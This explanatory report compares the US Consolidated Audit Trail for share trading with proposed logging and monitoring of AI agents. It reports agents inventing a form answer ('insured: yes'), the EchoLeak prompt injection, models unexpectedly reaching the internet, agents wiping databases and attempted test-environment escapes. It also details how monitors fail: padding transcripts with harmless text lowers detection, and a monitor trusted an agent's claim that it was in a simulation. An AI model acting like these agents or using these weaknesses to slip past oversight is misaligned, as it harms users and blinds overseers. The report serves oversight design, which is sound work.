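The CAT has not replaced blue sheets, which also cover bonds and can reach back further than the CAT's stored data. Blue sheets have become more important since the SEC removed names and addresses from the CAT, because a regulator who wants to know who is behind a trade now has to ask the broker.

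### From separate audit trails to one

An order audit trail is a chronological record of what happened to each order. The first large ones resulted from enforcement cases against self-regulatory organizations (SROs). In 1996, a settlement with the SEC required the National Association of Securities Dealers, which later became FINRA, to build an audit trail for stocks listed on Nasdaq. A settlement in 2000 required a group of options exchanges to do the same for options. FINRA later expanded its system to all listed stocks and added data from exchanges that paid it to police their markets.

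The existing audit trails were still hard to combine. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2010), the original proposal for a single system, described them as limited in scope and effectiveness. To see the whole market, staff had to convert records from several sources into one format and then match them. Some sources had no identifying fields in common, or had fields too coarse to tell similar orders apart, so staff had to link the records by hand. An investigator could have the same difficulty matching the app firm's logs of the roofing errand with the cloud host's.

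The SEC published the proposal on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the "flash crash", in which American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff at the SEC and the futures regulator did not publish their full findings on the crash until the end of September. The SEC wanted the new system to help regulators reconstruct such events, as well as find and investigate misconduct.

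The commission adopted the proposal as Rule 613 in July 2012. The rule ordered the SROs to design, build and run a database together, rather than setting up a government one, and left many of the technical details to them. According to the timeline in the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017), a web page that the commission has continued to update, the SROs submitted a plan in 2014 and replaced it with another in 2015, which the SEC approved in November 2016. They chose Thesys Technologies to run the database, then voted in February 2019 to replace Thesys with FINRA.

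Brokers joined in phases. FINRA retired its old stock audit trail in September 2021, once the new data was reliable enough, and on 15 July 2024, 12 years after the rule, the SROs told the SEC that the CAT was fully in place. This took longer than the SEC had expected, even though exchanges and brokers already kept electronic records of their trades. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that the SEC now wants to take direct control of the system while collecting substantially the same data.

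### What brokers and exchanges report

The SROs' joint plan, the CAT NMS Plan, has a manual of more than 800 pages, *CAT Industry Member Reporting Scenarios* (2025), that shows brokers how to report different kinds of order. In one of the simplest cases, a customer wants to buy 500 shares of a stock, XYZ, for no more than $10.00 each.

When the broker accepts the instruction, it records a "new order" event. The record includes the stock, the side (buy or sell), the price, the quantity and how long the order remains valid. It also includes the type of customer, a code for the account, whether a person handled the order manually, and the time to a millionth of a second. The broker gives the order a number, O11111.

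The broker then sends the order to an exchange and records an "order route" event. This record repeats the main terms, identifies the sender and destination, and adds a second number, XYZO555, for the order as sent. In the manual's example, the route comes 100 microseconds after the new order. The exchange reports accepting the order, followed by two trades, one for 200 shares and one for 300. This ordinary purchase produces five records from two organisations. If the first broker had passed the order to a second broker, the second broker would have reported receiving it and sending it on.

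FINRA CAT, the FINRA subsidiary that runs the database, links these records by matching the order numbers they share. O11111 connects the broker's two records. XYZO555 connects the broker's route to the exchange's acceptance, and the exchange's own number for the order connects the acceptance to the trades. The plan calls this a "daisy chain". FINRA CAT then gives every event in the chain the same identifier, so that a regulator can retrieve the order's full history at once.

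The chain works because the sender and the receiver both report the handover. If a broker reports sending an order and no exchange reports receiving it, somebody has made a mistake or left something out. Reporting both sides also creates a lot of duplicate data, and the SEC has asked whether one side's report would be enough. The database also needs reliable times to show the order of events, which can be only a few thousandths of a second apart. Rule 613 requires exchanges and brokers to synchronise their clocks.

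The data does not arrive in real time. In the table below, T is the day of the trade and all times are US Eastern.

| Deadline | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| T+1, 8 a.m. | Brokers and exchanges submit their records |
| T+1, noon | FINRA CAT finishes its first checks and tells firms about errors |
| T+2, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see the raw data |
| T+3, 8 a.m. | Firms submit corrections |
| T+6, 8 a.m. | Regulators can see the corrected and linked data |

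Some errors are obvious, such as a record with no price where the format requires one. Others appear only when FINRA CAT tries to join the records. If the broker in the example had typed XYZO556 on its route report, both firms' records would look valid, but FINRA CAT could not link them. It would report the failure, and the broker would have to correct it. The system also accepts data in several formats, which FINRA CAT has to convert into one. SEC staff have found that this can make the results harder to interpret.

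An exchange that wants to spot manipulation as it happens has to use live data from its own trading system. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is better suited to surveillance and investigations in the days and weeks afterwards.

### How the system identifies customers

The account code in the broker's report identifies an account at one firm. If the customer has an account with another broker, that broker will use an unrelated code. To link the accounts, the CAT needs an identifier that stays the same between brokers. For an American customer, the obvious candidate is a Social Security or taxpayer number. The original plan was to collect those numbers, but after objections the SROs designed a way to use them without storing them.

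The broker converts the customer's number into a substitute, the "transformed identifier". It sends only this identifier to an isolated part of the CAT, which converts it again into the CAT customer ID. Two brokers that start from the same Social Security number should get the same customer ID, although neither broker sees it. A regulator with a specific reason can then follow one customer's orders through every broker and exchange without knowing who the customer is.

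To identify a customer, the regulator lists the account codes that belong to the customer ID and asks each broker for the name behind its code. This step is currently clumsy because the blue-sheet system uses neither the account codes nor the customer IDs. FINRA has been considering a new request system built around the codes. The CAT NMS Plan's *Technical Documentation* also schedules new formats, starting on 7 December 2026, for the CAT customer files that carry transformed identifiers.

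The method is weakest for foreign customers. A foreign customer who shows two brokers different government documents may receive two customer IDs. The regulator would then see that customer's trades as belonging to two people.

### Volume and gaps

The CAT takes in far more data than its designers expected. The 2016 plan allowed for 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. According to figures that the SEC cites, the CAT took in 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024. The 2024 total is more than ten times the planned volume, or roughly 610 billion events per trading day.

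Options account for a large part of the increase. Dealers post prices for huge numbers of contracts and revise them constantly as the underlying stocks move. The median daily number of options quotes rose from about 8.8 billion in January 2017 to about 243.8 billion in March 2025. Most of these quotes never lead to a trade. To save money, the SEC has let the SROs delete options dealers' quotes after six months and everything else after three years.

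Some information is also exempt from reporting. Until July 2030, brokers and dealers do not have to report orders and prices they call out on an exchange floor. The SEC has permanently exempted electronic replies to a request for a price if the person replying would still have to confirm before any trade took place. It judged that this information was not worth the trouble of collecting, and any order that followed would be in the CAT anyway.

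Another exemption makes it harder to trace individual customers. Brokers often combine several customers' orders into one larger order before sending it to market. If a broker receives and executes orders on separate systems with no direct link between them, it does not have to report which customers' orders went into the combined one until January 2028. Until then, a regulator following the daisy chain back from the exchange may be able to trace the combined order to the broker but not to the customers.

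### A spoofing scheme on two exchanges

Spoofing means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Mark's 2019 law review article, *Spoofing and Layering*, describes the basic scheme. A trader places a large order that they do not want filled and a small order in the opposite direction that they do. Other traders, or more often their algorithms, react to the large order and move the price in the small order's favour. "Layering" spreads the false orders over several prices.

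Each round may earn very little, so the schemes tend to be repetitive. Mark cites an SEC case with more than 325,000 layered transactions and over eight million false orders. A former JPMorgan trader pleaded guilty to spoofing thousands of times between 2007 and 2016.

In this invented example, buyers are offering $10.00 for shares in XYZ and the lowest asking price is $10.04. A trader who wants the higher price offers 1,000 shares at $10.04 on Exchange B through Broker 2, but nobody buys them. The trader then uses an account at Broker 1 to enter two large bids on Exchange A. Another firm's algorithm predicts from the bids that the price is about to rise and buys the 1,000 shares. The trader cancels both bids less than half a second later.

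| Time | Exchange A's record | Exchange B's record | Broker and account code | CAT customer ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:15:01.500 | | Accepts order to sell 1,000 at $10.04 | Broker 2, R-58 | C-731 |
| 10:15:02.100 | Accepts order to buy 10,000 at $10.01 | | Broker 1, K-204 | C-731 |
| 10:15:02.300 | Accepts order to buy 10,000 at $10.02 | | Broker 1, K-204 | C-731 |
| 10:15:04.600 | | Sells all 1,000 at $10.04 | Broker 2, R-58 | C-731 |
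| 10:15:04.900 | Cancels both orders to buy | | Broker 1, K-204 | C-731 |

The trader has made $40 more than by selling immediately at $10.00. Exchange A has a record of two bids that lasted less than three seconds, which is unremarkable because honest dealers cancel orders all day as prices change. It can see from public price data that somebody sold 1,000 shares elsewhere at $10.04, but not that the seller also placed the two bids. Exchange B has a record of a small sale at the seller's asking price.

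The brokers also see only part of the scheme. Broker 1 knows about the cancelled bids and Broker 2 knows about the sale, so neither has much reason to file a suspicious activity report. Blue sheets would not reveal the scheme either, because they would show the sale but not the bids. A single broker's software could have matched the two sides, which is presumably why a careful spoofer would use more than one broker.

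In the CAT, the customer ID links all five rows. An analyst can see that the trader entered an order, then two much larger ones in the opposite direction, and cancelled those two as soon as the first had traded. This does not prove spoofing, because the trader might have wanted the shares and changed their mind. The same sequence 200 times in a month would be much harder to explain that way. The analyst would not have the complete, corrected data until six days after the trade, so the CAT could help build a case but could not have stopped the sale.

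European and British regulators would start with reports of completed trades. Since January 2018, investment firms there have had to report each trade to their national regulator by the end of the next working day, and Britain kept the system after it left the EU. The reports, which originally had 65 fields, identify the client directly, using a national identity number or similar code for a person and a standard 20-character code for a company. They also show which person or algorithm made the decision to trade. In this respect they contain more than the CAT, but unlike the CAT they leave out orders that never traded. Venues have to keep records of those orders for five years and provide them when the regulator asks. The regulator would receive the trader's sale automatically, with an identity attached, but would generally need a reason to ask Exchange A for the two bids.

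The CAT's advantage disappears if one side of the scheme takes place in a market it does not cover. It covers stocks and options but not futures, which have a different regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. According to Mark, most spoofing happens in futures, and the more sophisticated schemes work across markets whose prices move together. A trader could place the false orders in futures on a share index and the real order in a fund that tracks the same index, and the SEC's database would hold only the real order.

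## What a usable record of AI agent conduct would contain

The CAT can link a trader's orders because brokers and exchanges report the same fields under common rules. AI companies have not settled on a common format for agent logs. Each keeps the logs it needs for billing, fixing faults and spotting abuse, and some platforms keep very little. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) found that Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, offered only recent log entries, with no structured search or long-term history.

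### The fields

The table shows a possible record of the agent submitting the quote form in the roofing errand. It draws mainly on two published lists. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need to test each possible cause of an incident. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts from universities and industry to list what a report on an attack against an agent should contain. Neither paper tests its list on the private logs of a real incident.

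| Field | Metadata | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model version | Errand app 4.2 and the exact model version | The app's standing instructions to the model |
| Account and person | The app firm's account with the cloud host; a code for the homeowner | The homeowner's name and telephone number |
| Parent agent | None, because a person started the run | Any messages from a parent agent |
| Instruction | Time received; source (the user) | "Ask the roofing firm in the next town for a quote" |
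| Reasoning trace | Length | The text |
| Tool call | Browser; category "submit form"; action 12 of the run | The form's entries, including "insured: yes" |
| Target system | The roofing firm's domain name | The full web address and the page |
| Permission | May submit forms with approval; screen shown 09:04:14, approved 09:04:15 | The wording of the confirmation screen |
| Time | Start 09:04:17.2, end 09:04:18.0 | None |
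| Result | Form accepted | The confirmation page |
| Safety flags | None; version of the safety software | The passage behind any flag |

The metadata shows that the agent submitted a form with the homeowner's approval and raised no alarm. The only hint of trouble is that the homeowner approved the form within a second. To discover that the agent invented the "yes" on the form, an investigator has to compare the form with the homeowner's instruction, which are both content rather than metadata.

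Even that comparison might mislead, because the homeowner could have told the app months ago that the building was insured, and the app could have saved that fact. For this reason, Pustozerova and colleagues want the record to include everything the agent reads from or writes to its memory, and the version of any outside data it uses. They also recommend keeping as much as possible of the model's context, which is all the text and other data available to it at each step.

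The list separates what an agent could do from what it did. A company would record which tools were available and which the agent used, and how much independence the design allowed and how much the agent exercised. It would also record whose identity the agent used for each tool call, because an agent logged in as the homeowner can do different things from one with its own account. The list includes the authentication tokens for those accounts, but recording a reference to each token would be safer than recording a copy, which a thief could use.

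Browser agents create a further difficulty because they often act by clicking on a point on the screen. A record of "click at 412, 630" is accurate but almost useless until someone translates it into "ticked the box for an insured building". Pustozerova and colleagues call the difference between the two descriptions the "semantic gap". Translation software can make mistakes, so an investigator may still need the screenshot.

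The reasoning trace can help explain why an agent acted. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The trace might settle this, although Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its action.

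### Which actions need a category

An authority cannot count or compare tool calls until someone sorts them into kinds. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has made the largest attempt. Its paper *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogued 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main open standard for connecting agents to outside software. A language model sorted them into perception tools that read data, reasoning tools that analyse it, and action tools that change something outside the agent. Action tools grew from 27% to 65% of downloads over the period.

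The study divides action tools into seven kinds, using a scheme from CAISI. They cover logging in, operating a computer or browser, running code, using particular programs such as a calendar, controlling physical equipment, contacting people, and dealing with other agents.

An authority would probably want finer divisions, with separate categories for moving money, deleting data and changing who has access to an account. The number of MCP servers (packages of tools) that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Deleting data can be irreversible, and Stein cites cases in which agents wiped live databases. One popular package for Google Workspace lets agents change who has access to an account.

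The category has to describe the action, because it is often hard to tell from the tool what the agent did. An agent that controls a browser, for example, might use it to buy a sofa or file a tax return. General-purpose tools like this grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and Stein acknowledges that the study's method cannot classify what agents do with them.

A company would therefore need software to label each action, and some labels would be wrong. When 14 people with advanced degrees each checked 100 tools, they agreed with the language model's three-way sorting 81% of the time. Labels for a category such as "misleading statement" would be much less reliable than this three-way sorting. The download figures are also limited because they count installations and do not measure how often agents used a tool.

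### Joining records from different companies

The app firm, the cloud host and the roofing firm's website each hold part of the errand's record. The CAT joins fragments like these using order numbers that both sender and receiver report. Agents could use a similar method, in which the app creates a random number at the start of each run and attaches it to every request it sends to a model, a tool or another agent. Each recipient copies the number into its own log, so an investigator who finds it in two companies' logs knows the entries belong to the same run.

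Software engineers already trace faults this way. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, describes draft conventions that extend the method to MCP, so a trace can continue from the agent to an outside tool server, but says that not every MCP implementation follows them.

A run number does not show whose agent it was. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed agent identifiers for this purpose, which could be as simple as an extra line in the header of each request. An identifier might show only that an AI agent is involved, while a more specific one would link to an "agent card" with details such as the agent's underlying model, tools, permissions, developer and user. In one of the paper's examples, a regulator hears that an agent is running a financial scam, finds the identifier in the transaction records, looks up the card, and asks the company that runs the agent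 to investigate or shut it down. Stein and colleagues also urged governments to support identifiers.

An identifier could single out one user's agent, unlike the signature on ChatGPT's browser traffic. If it were a permanent public number, websites could use it to track that user across the internet. A new code for each run would prevent this, provided that only the company running the agent could trace the code to an account, much as only the broker can link an account code in the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to a name.

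Agents can also start other agents, possibly at other companies. If the new agent begins with a new run number and no reference to its parent, the record doesn't link the two. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, proposes that systems pass one another a shared "audit context" connecting the user's intention, each delegation, the authorisation and the action. The draft's supporters have sought an IETF session on forming a working group, which would also develop a common data model. NIST has a related project on how agents could prove their identity and permissions, and took public comments until 2 April 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

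Without a shared number, investigators have to rely on times and network addresses. A cloud service may send requests for thousands of agents from the same few addresses, so if the roofing website's clock is two minutes slow, its form could match many different runs. Pustozerova and colleagues list inconsistent clocks among the technical obstacles. Browser actions are much slower than electronic trades, so clocks that agree to within a tenth of a second would usually be enough.

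The website's log can also be used to check the company's account. Chan and colleagues suggest that both the company running the agent and the tool or service provider keep logs, since the provider can see effects that the agent's operator may miss. If the roofing firm has no record of a form arriving at 09:04, one of the two logs is wrong or incomplete.

Unlike a stock exchange, a roofing firm has no duty to report its side of an interaction with an agent, and it would be unreasonable to impose one on every website. A law could cover the large services that agents use for consequential actions, such as payment processors, email providers and code repositories, and leave investigators to ask smaller firms for their logs when needed.

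### Current logging standards and the EU rules

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity, already has names for many of these fields. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include the agent's identifier and version, the model, the conversation, any error, and the amount of text processed. Only the type of operation and the model's provider are always required. Prompts, outputs and standing instructions are "opt-in", with a warning that messages are likely to contain personal information. The conventions therefore separate metadata from content in roughly the way a government feed would need.

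OpenTelemetry's conventions have no agent field for permission or for the person on whose behalf the agent acts. OpenTelemetry built them to help engineers find out why software is slow or broken, and an engineer rarely needs to know whether the agent had authority to do what it did. The conventions are also still in "development" status, so the fields could change.

Other proposals come closer to what an investigator needs. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes mandatory fields for the agent's identity, type of action, outcome and trust level. Each record would contain a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so an altered record would no longer match the fingerprint in the next one. The proposal is one engineer's submission to the IETF, which has not adopted it. In another IETF draft, the platform that runs the log would sign each entry so that an agent could not forge its own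 history.

These methods protect a log from outsiders and from the agent, but less so from the company that operates it. The company could omit an action from the start, or change an entry and rebuild the whole chain. Sending each day's last fingerprint to an outside body would make later changes detectable. This would be especially useful for internal deployment, where no other company has a copy of the log.

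The EU AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems leave the contents of the records largely open. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from the German engineering association, explains that the logs must help identify risks, monitor the system after sale and oversee its operation. The act specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must record the times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and who checked the result.

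Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act does not specify log fields for tool calls, memory changes or delegation. They add that logs kept only for the six-month minimum could be deleted before anyone notices a slow-building attack. Amendments have postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for uses such as job screening, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

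Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. In June, Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was at the enquiry stage. According to VDE, the 2025 draft of the international standard covered errors, times, component identifiers and human interventions, and included a sample data structure, but did not impose a fixed format. Two companies could therefore follow it and still produce logs that an authority could not easily combine.

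### How far the comparison with trading holds

A share trade is a standard event, and a record of its buyer, seller, price, quantity and time contains most of what a regulator needs to know about what changed hands. Regulators also have a settled list of offences to look for, including insider dealing and spoofing.

An agent can do almost anything a person can do with a computer, and the meaning of an action often depends on the words the agent uses. An agent that sends 400 emails might be inviting wedding guests or defrauding pensioners, and the metadata could look the same. The law defines few kinds of agent misconduct. The false "yes" on the roofing form, for example, fits neither California's reporting law nor the federal agencies' definition of a control incident.

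The difference between trading records and records of AI agent conduct is smaller in some respects. Trading records don't contain intentions either, so regulators have to infer spoofing from repeated patterns. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to record their own activity in detail automatically, which human agents do not do. A reasoning trace may even contain a plan before the agent carries it out.

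Some agent actions are also nearly as standardised as a trade. A payment, for example, has a payer, a payee, an amount and a currency. Logins, deletions, changes to access rights and launches of other agents would all fit a fixed format, so a metadata feed could support much the same surveillance of these actions as the CAT does of orders.

For less structured actions, the permission field could partly make up for the lack of a list of offences. An agent that deletes 400 old emails is doing routine work if the user asked it to, but has failed seriously if the user only asked for a summary. By comparing permissions with actions, an authority could find agents that had exceeded their instructions without first deciding which laws they had broken.

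The main obstacle is that many permissions are given only in ordinary language. An instruction such as "Sort out my inbox" does not specify whether the agent may delete emails. The test would also miss an agent that did exactly what a criminal told it to do.

### What to standardise first

Records could most easily start with metadata that software can generate without interpreting content: run and action numbers, model version, account code, parent agent, tool, time, status and safety flags. A short list of action categories could follow, then fixed formats for recording payments, logins, deletions, access rights, code execution and the launch of other agents. A full record of permission would take longer, but companies could soon record whether an action needed approval and who gave it.

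Free text does not need a standard format yet. The company or its customer could keep it for a set period and include only its fingerprint in the metadata. If an authority later demanded the text, it could recompute the fingerprint to check that nobody had edited it. Each fingerprint would need to include a secret random value. Otherwise, anyone could identify a short answer such as "yes" by fingerprinting a few guesses. Ezell and colleagues recommend a similar split for incidents, with redacted logs in the report and complete logs available to investigators on request.

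Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting should cover the whole supply chain, because developers of open-weight models cannot easily observe incidents involving those models. A logging standard also needs to cover the whole chain, because one adopted only by frontier developers would leave out the app firm, which has the homeowner's original instruction.

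### How much data this would produce

There is no public count of agent runs, so any volume estimate rests on assumptions. The central case is 100 million runs a day across all the companies an American feed might cover. Meta released its Muse agents in September 2026, and Matias and Zhang put them at over four million users by mid-October. If four million people each started three runs a day, that would make 12 million. The remaining 88 million allows for growth, other companies' products, coding agents and business use.

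The central case also assumes 20 actions per run. In a survey that Stein cites, 68% of organisations restricted their agents, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person had to intervene. A run can continue after the person intervenes. The high case assumes a billion runs of 100 actions each.

Metadata takes up 1,000 bytes per action, enough for about 20 short fields. Text content, including the reasoning trace and the text of a web page, takes up 50,000 bytes per action. A screenshot brings the total to 500,000 bytes, though many agents, especially coding agents, don't need one for each action.

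| Daily volume | Central case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 2 billion | 100 billion |
| Metadata only | 2 TB | 100 TB |
| Text content | 100 TB | 5 PB |
| Text content and screenshots | 1 PB | 50 PB |

The CAT already handles about 610 billion events per trading day, roughly 300 times the central case and six times the high case, so a metadata feed would be within the range of an existing financial database. Growth could change this quickly. In Stein's data, downloads of agent tools rose 175-fold between January 2025 and February 2026, from 0.08 million to 14 million. If agent actions grew by the same factor, the central case would reach 350 billion a day.

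The way a company stores content could affect the total volume as much as the number of runs does. An agent's software often sends the model the whole history of the run with each new request, and OpenTelemetry's field for input messages holds that full history. If each action in a 20-action run adds *c* bytes, storing each item once takes 20*c* bytes, while saving the full history after every action takes *c* + 2*c* + … + 20*c*, or 210*c* bytes. The table's figures are based on storing each item once. If companies saved the full history each time, the central case would rise from one petabyte a day to more than ten.

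## How misconduct is found in large sets of logs

Even at the central estimate of two billion a day, agents take too many actions for people to read. AI companies therefore put their logs through a series of filters. The first filters use little compute and cover almost everything, and at the last stage investigators review a few dozen cases a week. A government that obtained the same records could use the same methods and would face the same problems.

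### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a condition written in advance, such as "the agent contacted an address outside its approved list". It can work on metadata or text, and it produces a list of matching records. Rules take little compute to run, and an investigator can explain exactly why a record matched.

In September 2026 Anthropic described a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, for cases in which its models had unexpectedly reached the internet. It first filtered for signs such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. An earlier search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records, and the agent had missed the set containing the fourth incident.

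Rules suited that search because internet access leaves recognisable traces in a log. They do worse when an action is acceptable in one context but not in another. *Owner-Harm* (2026) compared a rule-based system with an AI reviewer called Nous on 30,204 live calls by agents, and the two agreed on 99.47% of them. Nous flagged 157 calls that the rules had passed, mostly cases where an agent read something and then sent it to someone the owner had no reason to trust. It also blocked four legitimate calls that the rules had allowed. The comparison favours Nous, but Nous's developer checked only a sample of the 157 calls and already knew its verdict on them.

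### Automatic classifiers

Developers train a classifier on examples of acceptable and unacceptable text. It then scores an exchange or a proposed action for each type of misuse it covers. Classifiers can be fast enough to run before an action takes effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one that detects attempts to break out of a test environment, blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

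Anthropic also tested its existing classifiers on three of the four incidents. The cybersecurity classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifiers that check autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. Three cases are too few to estimate a detection rate.

A classifier covers only the types of misuse its developers thought of. If it scores each exchange separately, it can also miss an attack spread over hundreds of requests. It may also not be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, while about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges there. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the recording of flags.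 Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the stored conversations, and staff checked 62 flagged ones by hand. They found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help, according to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026).

A regulator that received only safety flags would have seen none from those platforms for most of a year, and might have concluded that the models were behaving well. It would also need to know how much traffic each classifier had screened. It could test whether flagging worked by sending known test cases through the system and seeing whether the flags came back.

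### Grouping similar runs

Analysts can group similar conversations without first defining misconduct. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in December 2024, was an early example. A model summarised each conversation, software grouped similar summaries, and a model titled each group for analysts to browse. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, even though no single conversation had broken the company's rules.

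*Hodoscope* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents. It compares groups of runs and highlights actions that are unusually common in one of them, and a person decides whether those actions are a problem. For example, a new model version that invents answers on web forms might tick "insured" far more often than the previous version when the user has said nothing about insurance. The comparison could reveal this without a classifier built to detect false insurance declarations.

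This comparison fails when every group misbehaves in the same way. It also tends to miss isolated cases, because 100 bad runs among 100 million would be scattered across groups of ordinary work unless they resembled one another. If the summary of the roofing errand said only "requested a quote", the false tick would be lost before the grouping began.

### Review by another AI model

A reviewing model receives an agent's transcript, often with the reasoning trace, and instructions about what to look for. It returns a score or a written explanation. Unlike a simple rule, it can compare a homeowner's instruction with the form the agent completed and detect that nothing in the instruction supports the answer about insurance.

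In an April 2026 risk update on its Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic published test results for the monitors it ran on its own staff's use of agents. The table shows results for the fuller of the two monitors, which used Claude Opus 4.6 to read both prompts and outputs.

| Material | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Invented transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 100% |
| Benchmark runs in which an agent with a reasoning trace attempts a hidden side task | 97% |
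| A harder benchmark | 87% |
| The harder benchmark, with long stretches of harmless text before and after | 32% |
| Real internal transcripts that showed recklessness or a security risk | 5 of 7 |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 1% |

The monitor did better on invented misconduct than on the real cases, although seven transcripts are a very small sample. The test with long stretches of harmless text is harsher than normal use, where the monitor runs many times during one transcript. The last row approximates the false-alarm rate, since nearly all ordinary traffic is presumably innocent.

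*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives more recent figures. Anthropic's monitors flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand on its most-used internal platform, and people reviewed about 50 of them. OpenAI's published data implied that it escalated between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding runs for review. Neither company monitored everything. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), only about half of the text from Anthropic's main agent tools reached the fuller monitor in August.

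Anthropic uses a second filter to get from 100,000 flags to 50 reviews. In April this filter discarded 95% of the fuller monitor's flags and summarised the rest. When staff planted five transcripts from a security exercise in a day's traffic, it surfaced four. It did not surface two real incidents in which the model had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, probably because Anthropic designed it to focus on the most dangerous behaviour. A regulator concerned about damage to customers' property would have wanted to see both.

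A reviewing model may also overlook the same things as the agent, especially if one company trained both. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the most worrying of the four incidents. The agent had written that it was working in a simulation, and the monitor treated this claim as true.

### Human investigation

Investigators start with a flagged transcript and add evidence the filters did not have, such as the account's history, records from the system the agent acted on, and interviews with whoever gave the instruction. They then determine what happened and who was responsible, which a regulator needs to know before it can act.

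Reviewing flagged activity is slow. In one incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. They calculate that a surge of 5,000 flags would take years to review at 50 a week, though a company could presumably bring in more reviewers in an emergency.

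Reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic found that its staff had dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. Pistillo and colleagues point out that no company has published a test of how often reviewers miss an agent's misconduct, so the rate is unknown. They suggest planting flaws in the logs and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. American airport security similarly adds images of fake weapons to screeners' X-ray displays.

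*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends the same kind of test, along with a limit on each reviewer's workload. When the queue exceeds the limit, the operator has to add reviewers, slow the system down or pause low-priority agents. The method in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) could help with the queue by ranking alerts by their likelihood of being false. It does not cancel any alerts, so a reviewer can still examine one that was ranked wrongly.

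### Precision when misconduct is rare

Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be real misconduct. It depends on how common misconduct is as well as on how good the screen is. If *p* is the share of runs that are bad, *c* the share of bad runs that the screen catches, and *w* the share of innocent runs that it wrongly flags, then:

precision = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*w*)

If one in a million of the 100 million daily runs involves misconduct, there are 100 such runs a day. A screen that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest produces 90 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones. Its precision is 0.09%, so an investigator would open about 1,100 cases for each real one. The assumed false-alarm rate is realistic, since Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand.

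A second screen could then check only the runs the first one flagged. If it catches 95% of the runs that involve misconduct and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about 86 true alerts and 100 false ones remain. Precision rises to 46%, which is workable for a team of investigators.

This result depends on the two screens making their mistakes independently, so that an innocent run the first screen wrongly flags is no more likely than any other innocent run to be flagged by the second. But the first screen's false alerts will tend to be odd-looking runs, such as a security engineer asking an agent to attack the company's own test server, and these are likely to look odd to the second screen too. Anthropic's second filter kept 5% of the flags it received, rather than 0.1%.

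The table compares these cases. The last row uses the results from Anthropic's second filter, including four of the five planted transcripts. The staffing column assumes each alert takes an hour and reviewers work five eight-hour days a week.

| Screening | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 90 | 100,000 | 0.09% | 17,500 |
| Two independent screens | 86 | 100 | 46% | 33 |
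| Second screen as at Anthropic | 72 | 5,000 | 1.4% | 890 |

A second screen of this kind can't recover the ten bad runs that the first one missed. To find those, a regulator could run both screens on every run and investigate any run that either one flagged. If their misses were independent, both screens would miss 0.5% of bad runs, or about one every two days. If they tended to miss the same runs, they could miss up to five a day. Either way, there could be as many as 200,000 false alerts a day. The screens' misses are more likely to be independent if they use different evidence. For example, one could use the agent's reasoning and the other only its actions, or the second could use the logs of the websites the agent visited.

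### What sampling can find

Checking a random sample takes less work than screening every run. If *k* runs contain misconduct and reviewers check a fraction *f* of all runs, the probability that they find at least one of the *k* is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*, assuming they recognise misconduct whenever they see it. If they catch only a share *c* of the bad runs they check, *fc* replaces *f*.

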